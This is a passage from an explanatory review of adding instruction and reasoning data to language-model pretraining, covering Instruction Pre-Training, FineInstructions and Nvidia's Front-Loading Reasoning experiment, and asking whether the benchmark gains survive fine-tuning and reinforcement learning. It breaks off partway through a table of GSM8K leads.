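# Instruction and reasoning data in language-model pretraining, and whether the gains survive post-training

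## Training stages and the kinds of data each one uses

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large collection of example text. They do this in stages, and for several years the stages used different kinds of data. A long first stage used general text, mostly web pages. A much shorter second stage used questions, instructions and worked solutions, and turned the text predictor into an assistant.

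The division between stages has blurred because developers now put a good deal of instruction and reasoning data into pretraining, much of it written by other language models for that purpose. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, puts the machine-written part of the models' pretraining data at roughly 10 trillion tokens, including worked mathematics and question-answering text.

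### Tokens and the loss

Tokens are the units a model reads and writes, such as whole words, fragments of words, digits, and punctuation marks. A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. The larger K2-Horizon models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The smallest model has only 64,256, so it uses more tokens for the same page of text.

Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The training text supplies the right answer, which is simply the token that follows. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, averaged over the text. For tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and parameters $\theta$:

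$$L_{\text{all}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. A token adds nothing to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which the loss fell steeply at first and then slowly, reaching about 1.7 after 7.1 trillion tokens. At that loss, the model gives the right token a probability of about 18%, as a geometric average. After each batch of text, the training program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the shift.

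### One fact in three forms

The loss applies to any text at all, so the kinds of training data differ only in what the text contains. Seven times 24 is 168. A model might meet that fact in any of these forms:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Web prose | The van brought seven crates of 24 bottles, and by noon all 168 stood in the cellar. |
| Question with a short answer | How many bottles are in 7 crates of 24? 168. |
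| Question with a reasoning trace | How many bottles are in 7 crates of 24? Split 24 into 20 and 4. 7 × 20 = 140 and 7 × 4 = 28. 140 + 28 = 168. Check: 168 ÷ 7 = 24. The answer is 168. |

Nothing in the prose version indicates that a product comes next. The sentence could have continued "and by noon all of them", and a model can predict most of it well without multiplying. The short question makes clear that a number must follow, but the model still has to get from 7 and 24 to 168 in one step. The last version breaks the calculation into small predictions, each easy given the one before, and includes intermediate steps and a check that people writing for the web usually leave out.

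General text is ordinary prose. Instruction-style data consists of questions or instructions, each followed by a response that can be anything from a single number to several pages. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the written intermediate steps that lead to an answer. "Reasoning data" should mean instruction-style data that contains such traces, but researchers use the phrase more loosely. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) apply it to a 336-billion-token collection that ranges from simple questions and answers to multi-turn dialogues and varies widely in depth of reasoning.

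### The stages in order

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data and settings for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the 7-billion-parameter version trained on 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, code and other text. The first release of the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days. All but nine of those days went to pretraining and the two shorter stages that follow it with the same loss: mid-training and an extension to longer documents.

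Mid-training keeps the next-token objective but changes the data. *ReMiT* (2026) describes two simultaneous shifts at this stage, from bulk web text to a smaller, better mixture rich in code, science and reasoning, and from a steady learning rate to one that falls quickly towards zero. The term is recent. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024 and notes that it has no agreed, precise definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) defines it as an intermediate phase that mixes specialised data with general pretraining data. If the mixture contains no general data, the phase is called continued pretraining. The length of mid-training varies widely. Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of its pretraining length, while the largest K2-Horizon model used about 1.9 trillion, or about 13%, and also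 extended its context window during this stage.

Everything after that is post-training. It usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example prompts and responses. The loss is the same cross-entropy, but it normally counts only the tokens of the response:

$$L_{\text{resp}} = -\frac{\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{t} m_t},\qquad m_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_t \text{ belongs to the response}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

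The zeros and ones form a mask that excludes the question from the loss. *CODEBLOCK* (2026) points out that masked tokens stay in the context, so the model still conditions on the question. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives essentially this formula, and *Motif 3* (2026) applies the same mask. After this stage, many developers add a round of preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses.

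Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) drops the target text altogether. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, a program checks them (against a known answer, say, or a set of software tests), and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under that name, putting a checking function where earlier reinforcement learning had used a second model trained to imitate human ratings. In the form that *DéjàQ* (2026) uses, training maximises

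$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(x)}\big[\,r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))\,\big]$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ an attempt that the model $\pi_\theta$ has written, and $r$ is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails. The second term charges the model for drifting away from a reference version of itself, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price. A problem that the model never solves yields no successful attempt to reinforce, which is one reason to care what the earlier stages have supplied.

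Fine-tuning usually comes before reinforcement learning, but not always. The largest K2-Horizon model went through reinforcement learning first and fine-tuning afterwards, and two of the smaller K2-Horizon models had no reinforcement learning.

### The same document in pretraining and in fine-tuning

Suppose the bottle question turns up once in a pretraining corpus and once in a fine-tuning set. Let the question have $m$ tokens and the response $n$, and let $S_q$ and $S_r$ be the summed negative log-probabilities of each part. Then

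$$(m+n)\,L_{\text{all}} = S_q + S_r, \qquad n\,L_{\text{resp}} = S_r .$$

The pretraining loss on the document includes every term of the fine-tuning loss, plus the terms for predicting the question. Pretraining and fine-tuning otherwise differ in only a few settings.

Masking is the most visible of these, and for reasoning data it matters least. If a question takes 12 tokens and its short answer takes 2, the mask removes 12 of 14 loss terms. If a 2,000-token trace replaces the short answer, the mask removes 12 of 2,012. Masking can also be partial. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) gave prompt and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1 and trained 525 models across the range. The usual fine-tuning setting (0 for the prompt, 1 for the response) gave the best average score in none of their 15 pairings of model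 and dataset, and the pretraining setting (1 for both) did so in one. Their best settings beat the usual one by 6.55% on average, but some of that gain must come from selection, because they chose the best of 35 settings using the same benchmarks they report.

Mid-training and fine-tuning also differ in the mixture fraction of instruction data, meaning its share of the training tokens. Ettinger and colleagues drew 1.1% of Olmo 3's mid-training mix from Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples, so web pages, code and mathematics far outweighed those examples in any one batch. Fine-tuning data consists entirely of prompts and responses.

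Training stages also differ in how often they repeat data. The Olmo 3 team capped repetition of the best web pages at seven times and made two full passes, or epochs, over its fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning can benefit from far more repetition. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, held the number of training steps fixed and found that 128 epochs on 400 long reasoning traces beat one epoch on 51,200 by 12 to 26 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The repetition partly taught models to finish their answers. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers within the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs.

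The last setting is the learning rate, and here the figures for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 show the usual slope:

| Stage | Training tokens | Tokens per batch | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 4.2 million | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mid-training | 100 billion | 2.1 million | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 45.4 billion | 1 million | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Other teams lower the learning rate further. Akter and colleagues went from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 5 × 10⁻⁶ in fine-tuning, a factor of 60, and then to 1 × 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning. For OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller model, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ in mid-training, 3 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning and 5 × 10⁻⁷ in reinforcement learning. But when fine-tuning is large enough, it can differ from mid-training mostly in name. The largest K2-Horizon model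 began fine-tuning at the learning rate of its last mid-training stage and continued for 330 billion tokens, more than three times the length of Olmo 3's entire mid-training.

### Base models, instruct models and chat templates

A base model is a language model before post-training. An instruct model has been post-trained to follow instructions and answer in conversation. The RLHF Book's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* illustrates the difference with a question about the capital of France. A base model may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are common in its training text, while an instruct model answers "Paris".

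A chat template is a fixed rule for turning the messages in a conversation into a single sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each message starts and ends and whether it comes from the user, the assistant or the developer's standing instructions. When the model is generating a reply, the sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes until it produces the marker that closes it. Ettinger and colleagues left these markers out of Olmo 3's mid-training data and separated the messages with blank lines instead, so the base model was trained on the conversations as ordinary text.

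### How researchers keep score

Six benchmarks recur in this literature:

- GSM8K tests grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
- MATH-500 tests competition-style school mathematics with 500 problems.
- AIME, an American mathematics contest, tests harder multi-step problems, 30 a year, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.
- MMLU tests knowledge with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
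- GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry with multiple-choice questions that experts wrote.
- LiveCodeBench tests programming, and grades each solution by running it.

Some of these tests now barely distinguish between large models. In *K2-Horizon*'s comparison of eight current models, every score on GPQA-Diamond lies between 86.7% and 92.9%. The tests still distinguish between models of a few billion parameters, which are small enough for researchers to run controlled experiments on.

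Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, researchers often sample several. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With n samples for a problem, c of them correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. One correct answer in four samples gives a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@2 of 0.5. The choice of k can change the picture a great deal: one of Kopiczko and colleagues' fine-tuned Olmo 3 models averaged 42.3% on the 2024 AIME over 16 attempts per problem, yet solved 80% of the problems at least once.

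A model forgets when training on new data weakens its earlier abilities. Liu and colleagues measure forgetting by how much the model's loss on held-out pretraining text rises from the start to the end of fine-tuning. Others look for a fall in benchmark scores.

### Three open questions

The disputes over instruction and reasoning data in pretraining are about whether such data raises reasoning scores by the end of pretraining and, if so, whether the advantage survives once every model has gone through the same post-training. Akter and colleagues use the term "catch-up hypothesis" for the sceptical view that a model pretrained without reasoning data can close the gap through more intensive fine-tuning. Whether the advantage survives matters financially because repeating pretraining costs much more than repeating fine-tuning.

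A "base model" has not gone through the instruction-tuning stage, but it may already have trained on fine-tuning examples. Kopiczko and colleagues chose the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 as checkpoints from before any instruction tuning, yet at least Olmo 3 had already trained on such examples during mid-training.

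## Turning ordinary text into questions and answers for pretraining

People have written far less question-and-answer data than a pretraining run could use. The first developers to include such data in pretraining used existing datasets. Later developers used language models to turn web pages into questions and answers, so quantity was no longer the limit. Measuring the benefit then became the harder problem, because most benchmarks consist of questions, and a model trained on questions and answers may score higher without any gain in knowledge or reasoning.

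### Labelled datasets in the pretraining mix

The idea goes back at least to T5, a family of Google models. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes a framework that treats every language task, including summarisation and classification, as producing output text from input text. Labelled datasets in that form can be added directly to a pretraining corpus, and the T5 team tried this with some of its models.

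*ExT5* (Aribandi, Tay and colleagues, 2021) scaled the idea up to 107 datasets with 18 million labelled examples. Its smallest model was pretrained on about two pieces of web text for every labelled example. After fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a group of eight language-understanding tasks, it scored 79.9, compared with 76.1 for a standard T5 model of the same size. A third model, trained on the 107 datasets in a separate stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, scored 78.1 despite using more compute in total. The labelled examples therefore helped more when mixed into pretraining than when used after it, and the benefit lasted through fine-tuning.

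The lead over standard T5 also shrank as the models grew, from 3.8 points at the smallest size to 2.0, 0.7 and finally 0.4 at the largest, although scores around 90 leave little room to improve. The 107 datasets included SuperGLUE's own tasks but not ARC, a set of school science questions, where scores rose by 9.9 points for the smallest model and 8.2 for the next size up.

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) did something similar with Galactica, Meta's next-token language model for science. Its corpus of 106 billion tokens included 358 million tokens of task prompts, about 0.3%, most of them on the properties of chemicals. Only 9 million tokens held worked reasoning, which Taylor and colleagues enclosed in special markers. They suspected that smaller models often have the knowledge to answer a question but have seen too few examples of the task.

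Those 9 million tokens had a visible effect. The 120-billion-parameter model averaged 41.3% on the mathematical parts of MMLU when it wrote its steps between the markers, and 35.8% without them. On MATH, the larger set of competition problems behind MATH-500, it scored 16.6% with the markers and 20.4% with five worked examples in the prompt. Taylor and colleagues thought that instruction tuning would probably improve Galactica further, and did not offer prompts in pretraining as a replacement for it.

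### Instruction Pre-Training

In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write questions and answers about a given passage. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on existing datasets of passages with questions and answers, such as reading-comprehension tests, and computed the loss only on the questions and answers. Each training sequence held several passages from the same dataset, so this "instruction synthesizer" learned to keep the same style of question across passages.

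The synthesizer then read raw web text and wrote about five question-answer pairs for each piece, at about 52 tokens per pair. In the next round, Cheng and colleagues put the first text and its pairs before a second text, and the synthesizer wrote new pairs in a similar pattern. They joined the rounds into one document, with each text followed by its questions and answers. This is the layout of a few-shot prompt, in which a user shows a model some solved examples before the real question. They then pretrained a new model on these documents with the ordinary loss on every token, including the raw text and questions.

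The experiment in pretraining from scratch started with 100 billion tokens of web text and converted a fifth of the pieces into 200 million question-and-answer pairs, or about 10 billion tokens. A model with 500 million parameters averaged 46.6 over nine benchmarks, against 45.1 for one trained on the same number of tokens of raw text. At 1.3 billion parameters, the averages were 49.7 and 48.6. The smaller model averaged only 44.4 when the web text was supplemented with just the synthesizer's fine-tuning data, so the gain must have come from the generated pairs.

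Cheng and colleagues also instruction-tuned the two 500-million-parameter models and tracked their MMLU scores during tuning. The model that had seen pairs in pretraining soon pulled ahead and kept improving steadily, which they attribute to the similarity between the tasks in the two stages. This directly tests whether the advantage survives fine-tuning, but the test is small and did not include reinforcement learning. Both models also started at about 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the early lead might only mean that one model learned the multiple-choice format sooner.

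The larger gains came from continued pretraining. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B further on biomedical abstracts and on financial news, with and without generated pairs, and mixed general instruction data into both versions:

| Model | Biomedical average | Finance average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no further training | 53.6 | 70.1 |
| Further training on raw text | 58.4 | 72.0 |
| Further training on text with pairs | 61.3 | 74.7 |
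| Llama 3 70B, no further training | 63.9 | 71.9 |

The few-shot layout seems to matter. With documents from a single round, the averages were 58.5 and 73.1, no better than with the general instructions alone. In finance, nearly all of the gain over raw text came from one benchmark of questions about financial reports, ConvFinQA, where the score rose from 62.9 to 74.6. ConvFinQA was also one of the datasets used to fine-tune the synthesizer, so the synthesizer had already been trained to write questions of that kind.

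The generated answers were often wrong. GPT-4 checked the question-answer pairs for 500 texts and judged 70% to 86% of the answers accurate, depending on the domain.

### FineInstructions

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) argue in *FineInstructions* that questions modelled on academic datasets are narrow. They instead collected about 21.5 million user queries from chatbot logs, search engines, forums and existing instruction datasets. After filtering these, they used a small language model to turn each of about 18 million queries into a template by replacing its specifics with descriptions of what belongs there. For example, one template is a question about the effects of a condition, with a slot for "a medical or psychological condition". The model also described the kind of document that could supply both the missing details and the answer.

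Matching documents to templates is a search problem. An embedding model converts each description and each document into a list of numbers, so that texts with related content end up close together. A single embedding would blur a long page, so Patel and colleagues add five local ones. Each is a weighted average over the document's $T$ tokens, with weights that peak at an evenly spaced centre:

$$w_{k,t} \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t-c_k}{0.05\,T}\right)^{2}\right),\qquad c_k=\frac{k}{6}\,T,\qquad k=1,\dots,5$$

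In a 1,200-token page, the weight curves are centred at tokens 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000, each with a standard deviation of 60 tokens. A template becomes a candidate if its similarity to one of the page's embeddings exceeds 0.865.

A second small model fills in the template's slots and picks out a passage that answers the question. At least 80% of each answer must be copied from the document. To save computing, the model writes only the first and last words of an excerpt, and a program copies the rest. A judge model then grades each question-answer pair from 1 to 5, and only pairs graded 4 or 5 are kept. In one case, the pipeline matched a template about medical conditions to a forum argument over flossing. It produced the question "what effects does diabetes have?" and took the answer from one of the posts, including its spelling mistakes.

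Researchers then trained models from scratch on such pairs alone. Patel and colleagues compared 1.8-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 300 billion tokens derived from Nemotron-CC, a web corpus from Nvidia. One baseline used the original documents. Another used WRAP, a method in which a model rewrites web text in other styles. *Rephrasing the Web*, the 2024 paper that introduced WRAP, attributes its gains partly to better text and partly to styles that resemble those of the evaluations. Two further baselines used Nvidia's synthetic data, one with only questions and answers and one with the full mixture of rewriting tasks.

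| Training data | MixEval (%) | MixEval-Hard (%) | MT-Bench-101 (of 10) | Win rate of FineInstructions on AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 24.0 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 63.6 |
| WRAP rephrasing | 22.8 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 65.1 |
| Nvidia questions and answers | 27.1 | 18.9 | 3.4 | 76.1 |
| Nvidia full mixture | 24.5 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 65.9 |
| FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 | – |

MixEval's questions come from academic benchmarks. The other two tests use open-ended requests, and on AlpacaEval a judge model picks the better of two answers. Nvidia's question-answer data was the strongest baseline on MixEval and the weakest on the open-ended tests, which suggests that each kind of data helps most on tests that resemble it.

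On the 23-billion-token corpus from Cheng and colleagues' work, FineInstructions reached 31.7 on MixEval. Instruction Pre-Training reached 19.8 and the original documents 17.8.

### Ability or readiness to answer

Patel and colleagues tested each of these models straight after pretraining and report no instruction tuning. The models trained on original documents received the questions in a template with the labels "Instruction:" and "Answer:", which their training had not prepared them for, while the FineInstructions model had seen that template about a billion times. The results therefore reflect both what a model can do and how readily it responds to a question in the expected way, which instruction tuning would help to separate.

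The breakdown of MixEval points to readiness as a large part of the gain:

| Part of MixEval | Questions | Original documents (%) | Nvidia questions and answers (%) | FineInstructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (recall of facts) | 1,328 | 20.4 | 23.0 | 20.9 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 681 | 28.0 | 33.5 | 45.2 |
| DROP (questions on a passage) | 473 | 13.6 | 19.9 | 38.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 202 | 22.8 | 29.7 | 39.1 |
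| ARC (multiple choice) | 91 | 20.9 | 40.7 | 49.5 |
| GSM8K | 40 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| MATH | 31 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 |

On TriviaQA, which requires a model to produce facts from memory, the FineInstructions model scored barely higher than the model trained on the original documents. Its lead was much larger on questions about a supplied passage and on multiple-choice questions, where the model trained on the original documents did about as well as guessing. The two models seem to have learned about equally many facts, but the FineInstructions model was much better at choosing an option.

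A FineInstructions model with 300 million parameters scored 31.9 on MixEval, almost matching the 33.0 of a standard model with 7 billion parameters. Much of the score probably depends on having learned how to answer, since it seems unlikely that better data made up for a 23-fold difference in size. At 7 billion parameters, FineInstructions scored higher than the standard model on MixEval (42.6 against 33.0) but slightly lower on MT-Bench-101 (4.3 against 4.4).

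Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the formats in the comparison may look mismatched. They reply that the synthetic baselines also turn documents into queries and responses, so the advantage over those must come from better questions and filtering. They also read responses from each method and found few degenerate ones. However, the first reply doesn't apply to the comparison with the original documents, and it applies only partly to the question-answer baselines. The questions in those baselines are usually appended to a document and make sense only alongside it, whereas the tests mostly ask questions on their own. On the smaller corpus, the TriviaQA score rose from 3.2% to 13.2%, which is some evidence of a real gain in knowledge, but the lower-scoring model may simply have been bad at responding after training on so little text.

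The obvious remedy is to give every model the same fine-tuning before testing it. Cheng and colleagues did so at a small scale. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* also evaluates models pretrained on rephrased data after supervised fine-tuning and reports "increasing but inconclusive results" that depend heavily on the benchmark.

### Comparisons at scale

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, avoided the format problem by measuring loss on held-out text. They trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, on web text and three kinds of synthetic data. One was web text rewritten in clean, encyclopedia-like prose, another was web text recast as questions and answers, and the last was new textbook chapters that a model wrote from keywords. For a model of fixed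 size, they fitted the loss after $D$ training tokens with

$$L(D)=\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $E$ is the loss that remains however much data the model gets, and $B$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly it gets there.

Used alone, no type of synthetic data did much better than ordinary web text, and textbooks did notably worse. But at the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of question-answer data fell from about 50% in small runs to about 30% in larger ones. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two thirds never did.

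Loss is also a biased measure, because the held-out text was mostly prose, which favours models trained on prose. Patel and colleagues concede that their question-only training would probably look worse by this measure. Kang and colleagues did not test reasoning or post-trained models.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used benchmarks instead, and compared a dozen ways of rewriting web pages under the same conditions. Each 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 21 billion tokens, half synthetic and half good web text, and then answered questions from 12 benchmarks with three solved examples in the prompt. These are some of the average scores:

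| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Word problems with worked solutions | 15.31 |
| Tables, each with a question and answer | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| DCLM, the best web-only corpus | 13.77 |
| Paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| The same good web text, without rewriting | 11.82 |

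Scores varied by 0.16 to 0.49 between repeated runs, so the order of the middle rows means little. The gap between the structured formats and plain paraphrase is more convincing. Niklaus and colleagues warn that general data quality is different from a match with the benchmark's format, and the individual scores support this distinction. In a related comparison, the table format scored 18.72 points higher than DCLM on SQuAD v2, a test of finding answers in a passage, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, from 9.25 to 7.66.

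In a separate sweep of mixture fractions, the best results came at 60% to 80% synthetic data, about twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. The difference in metrics probably explains some of this gap, since the question format helps on benchmarks but not on prose loss. Both teams found that larger generators stop helping beyond a certain size, which was about 8 billion parameters for Kang and colleagues and about 1 billion for Niklaus and colleagues.

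### Short answers and long reasoning traces

Most of the data in these experiments has short answers, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of long reasoning traces. In the example of seven crates of 24 bottles, a synthesizer can write "How many bottles stood in the cellar? 168." from a page that gives the total. The pair is correct, but a model that has just read the page can answer by copying the number. Neither the page nor the answer shows the multiplication, which a reasoning trace would have to supply.

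FineInstructions shows this limit clearly because its answers are copied almost entirely from the source text. Copying helps prevent invented facts, and the question format makes a page's facts easier to use, but the answers can't supply steps that the original writer left out.

The benchmark results fit this account. Question-answer data improved multiple-choice scores and reading comprehension, while GSM8K and MATH scores stayed near zero in Patel and colleagues' experiment. This result gives no evidence that short answers help with mathematics, but it doesn't prove they are useless, because the models were small and MixEval included only 71 questions from the two tests combined.

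Niklaus and colleagues' word problems come closest to reasoning data, since the prompt asks for a step-by-step solution. The generator SmolLM2 completed only 68% of its solutions, while Qwen3 completed all of them, yet models trained on SmolLM2's data performed better. The benefit of the word problems may therefore not come from correct steps. Niklaus and colleagues think SmolLM2's data worked better because it was more varied. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs from Qwen3 opened with the same word.

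Post-training may also affect the benefits of the two kinds of data differently. A brief round of fine-tuning can teach a model to answer in a given format, so an advantage that comes from already knowing the format could disappear once every model has been fine-tuned. Learning to reason through many steps may take far more examples. Akter and colleagues' collection contains both kinds of data, and they continued their experiment through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

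## An experiment that followed reasoning data from pretraining to reinforcement learning

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter and colleagues at Nvidia pretrained four language models from scratch, three with added reasoning data and one without, and gave all four the same fine-tuning. They then put two of the models through reinforcement learning, and the one pretrained with reasoning data scored almost 19 percentage points higher. They conclude that reasoning data in pretraining lays a foundation that later fine-tuning can't fully replace, even with more data.

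The lead is large, and much of it is probably real. There is weaker evidence that the lead grows from stage to stage and that it comes from training on the data early rather than training on more of it.

### Four pretraining mixtures

All four models have 8 billion parameters and a hybrid design. Some layers use attention, which draws on every earlier token, and others use Mamba-2, which carries forward a running summary of fixed size. Each model trained on 1 trillion tokens, mostly from a general corpus of 6.2 trillion. They differed in the reasoning data that replaced some of the general text:

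| Model | Added reasoning data | Samples | Average length of a trace | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | – | – | – |
| Long-trace model | OpenThoughts | 1.2 million | Over 10,000 tokens | 6 to 7 |
| Diverse model | Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1 | 268 million | About 550 tokens | About a quarter |
| Combined model | Both | 269 million | Mostly short | About a quarter |

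The pass counts are rough estimates based on dataset sizes. Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, Nvidia's 336-billion-token collection, is 56% mathematics, 17% code, and 27% science and general topics. OpenThoughts is a public dataset of mathematics, code, and science problems with long solutions by QwQ-32B, a strong reasoning model. Akter and colleagues treat the Nvidia collection as large and diverse but uneven in quality, and OpenThoughts as small, narrow, and high-quality.

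Accounts of the schedule differ. Akter and colleagues' project page describes a mix of 80% general text and 20% reasoning data but doesn't give its starting point. If the mix applied to all trillion tokens, each model would have trained on 200 billion tokens of reasoning data. A summary of the version accepted at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, instead describes 600 billion tokens of general text followed by 400 billion tokens of the 80/20 mix, which comes to 80 billion tokens of reasoning data per model. All the estimates here use the 80 billion figure.

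If the later account is right, the experiment is less about early exposure than its title suggests, because the last 400 billion tokens fit Liu and colleagues' definition of mid-training. At 40% of the run, though, that phase was unusually long for mid-training.

The baseline may also have trained on some question-and-answer data. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), which describes the models Nvidia built the general corpus for, lists synthetic science questions and fine-tuning-style examples among their pretraining data. It is unclear how much of this data the baseline was trained on. The baseline solved 59.74% of GSM8K's word problems straight after pretraining, so its general text probably included a lot of mathematics. If that text also included worked solutions, the experiment understates the difference between pretraining with some reasoning data and with none.

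The average OpenThoughts trace was too long for the 8,192-token context used in pretraining, so the long-trace model probably saw many solutions in pieces, some without the question and others without the final answer. On the paper's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and research, a reader asked Akter and colleagues whether they had cut long examples at random or kept them whole. A saved copy of the page has no reply.

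### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Akter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 4.8 million samples with a context of 32,000 tokens, long enough for a typical OpenThoughts trace. They fine-tuned each model separately on OpenThoughts, the Nemotron collection and the two combined, which gave twelve pairings of pretraining and fine-tuning data. OpenThoughts has only 1.2 million samples, so 4.8 million is four passes over it.

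For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, a common form of RLVR. At each step the model wrote eight attempts at each of 128 problems. A checker gave each attempt a reward $r_i$, and GRPO turned the rewards into weights by comparing each attempt with the others at the same problem:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

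Suppose two of eight attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right attempt gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, and the problem contributes no signal.

Only the baseline and the combined model went through reinforcement learning, both after fine-tuning on OpenThoughts. It is hard to guess from the other two models' fine-tuned scores how they would have ranked. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning only on short examples can raise scores before reinforcement learning but often leads to worse results after it.

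### Scores at each stage

| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on OpenThoughts | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.70 | 29.92 | 37.92 |
| Baseline with doubled fine-tuning | – | 34.01 | – |
| Long-trace model | 54.98 | 37.33 | – |
| Diverse model | 64.09 | 46.70 | – |
| Combined model | 64.07 | 50.95 | 56.66 |

Scores can be compared within a column but not across a row, because each column averages a different set of benchmarks. The pretraining average covers mathematics, science, code and common sense. The fine-tuning average drops common sense and adds instruction following, AIME, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench. Scores fall after fine-tuning because the tests are harder. The last column is a plain average of eight reasoning benchmarks.

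Most of the gain after pretraining came from mathematics, where the diverse model averaged 75.56 and the baseline 47.17. Code rose by 9 points and science by 7. All four models scored between 75.6 and 76.8 on common-sense tests, so the reasoning data did no visible harm there.

Some of this lead could come simply from the models being readier to answer questions, as with the short question-answer data, and fine-tuning should remove much of that. After fine-tuning, the diverse model was still almost 17 points ahead of the baseline, and the combined model was 21 points ahead.

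Some of the differences on individual tests were very large. After fine-tuning, the combined model solved 41.88% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 8.12% for the baseline. On MATH-500 it scored 90.85% to the baseline's 69.90%, and on LiveCodeBench 35.55% to 10.48%. Akter and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem on AIME and four on the other tests, so luck in sampling answers can't explain differences this large. Luck in training is harder to rule out because they trained only one model on each pretraining mixture, but the two models with the most varied data both did much better than the baseline.

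### Whether the lead grew

Akter and colleagues describe the advantage as compounding. Their project page reports that the reasoning-pretrained models led by 16% after pretraining, 9.3% after fine-tuning and 19% after reinforcement learning. The 16% is a relative increase, equal to 8.35 percentage points, while the other two figures are differences in points. The 8.35-point lead compares the average of three models with the baseline. The 19-point lead compares only the combined model, which had the highest score after fine-tuning, with the baseline.

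Comparing the same two models on the same benchmarks gives a different picture. These are the combined model's leads over the baseline, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.4 | 11.6 | 9.2 |
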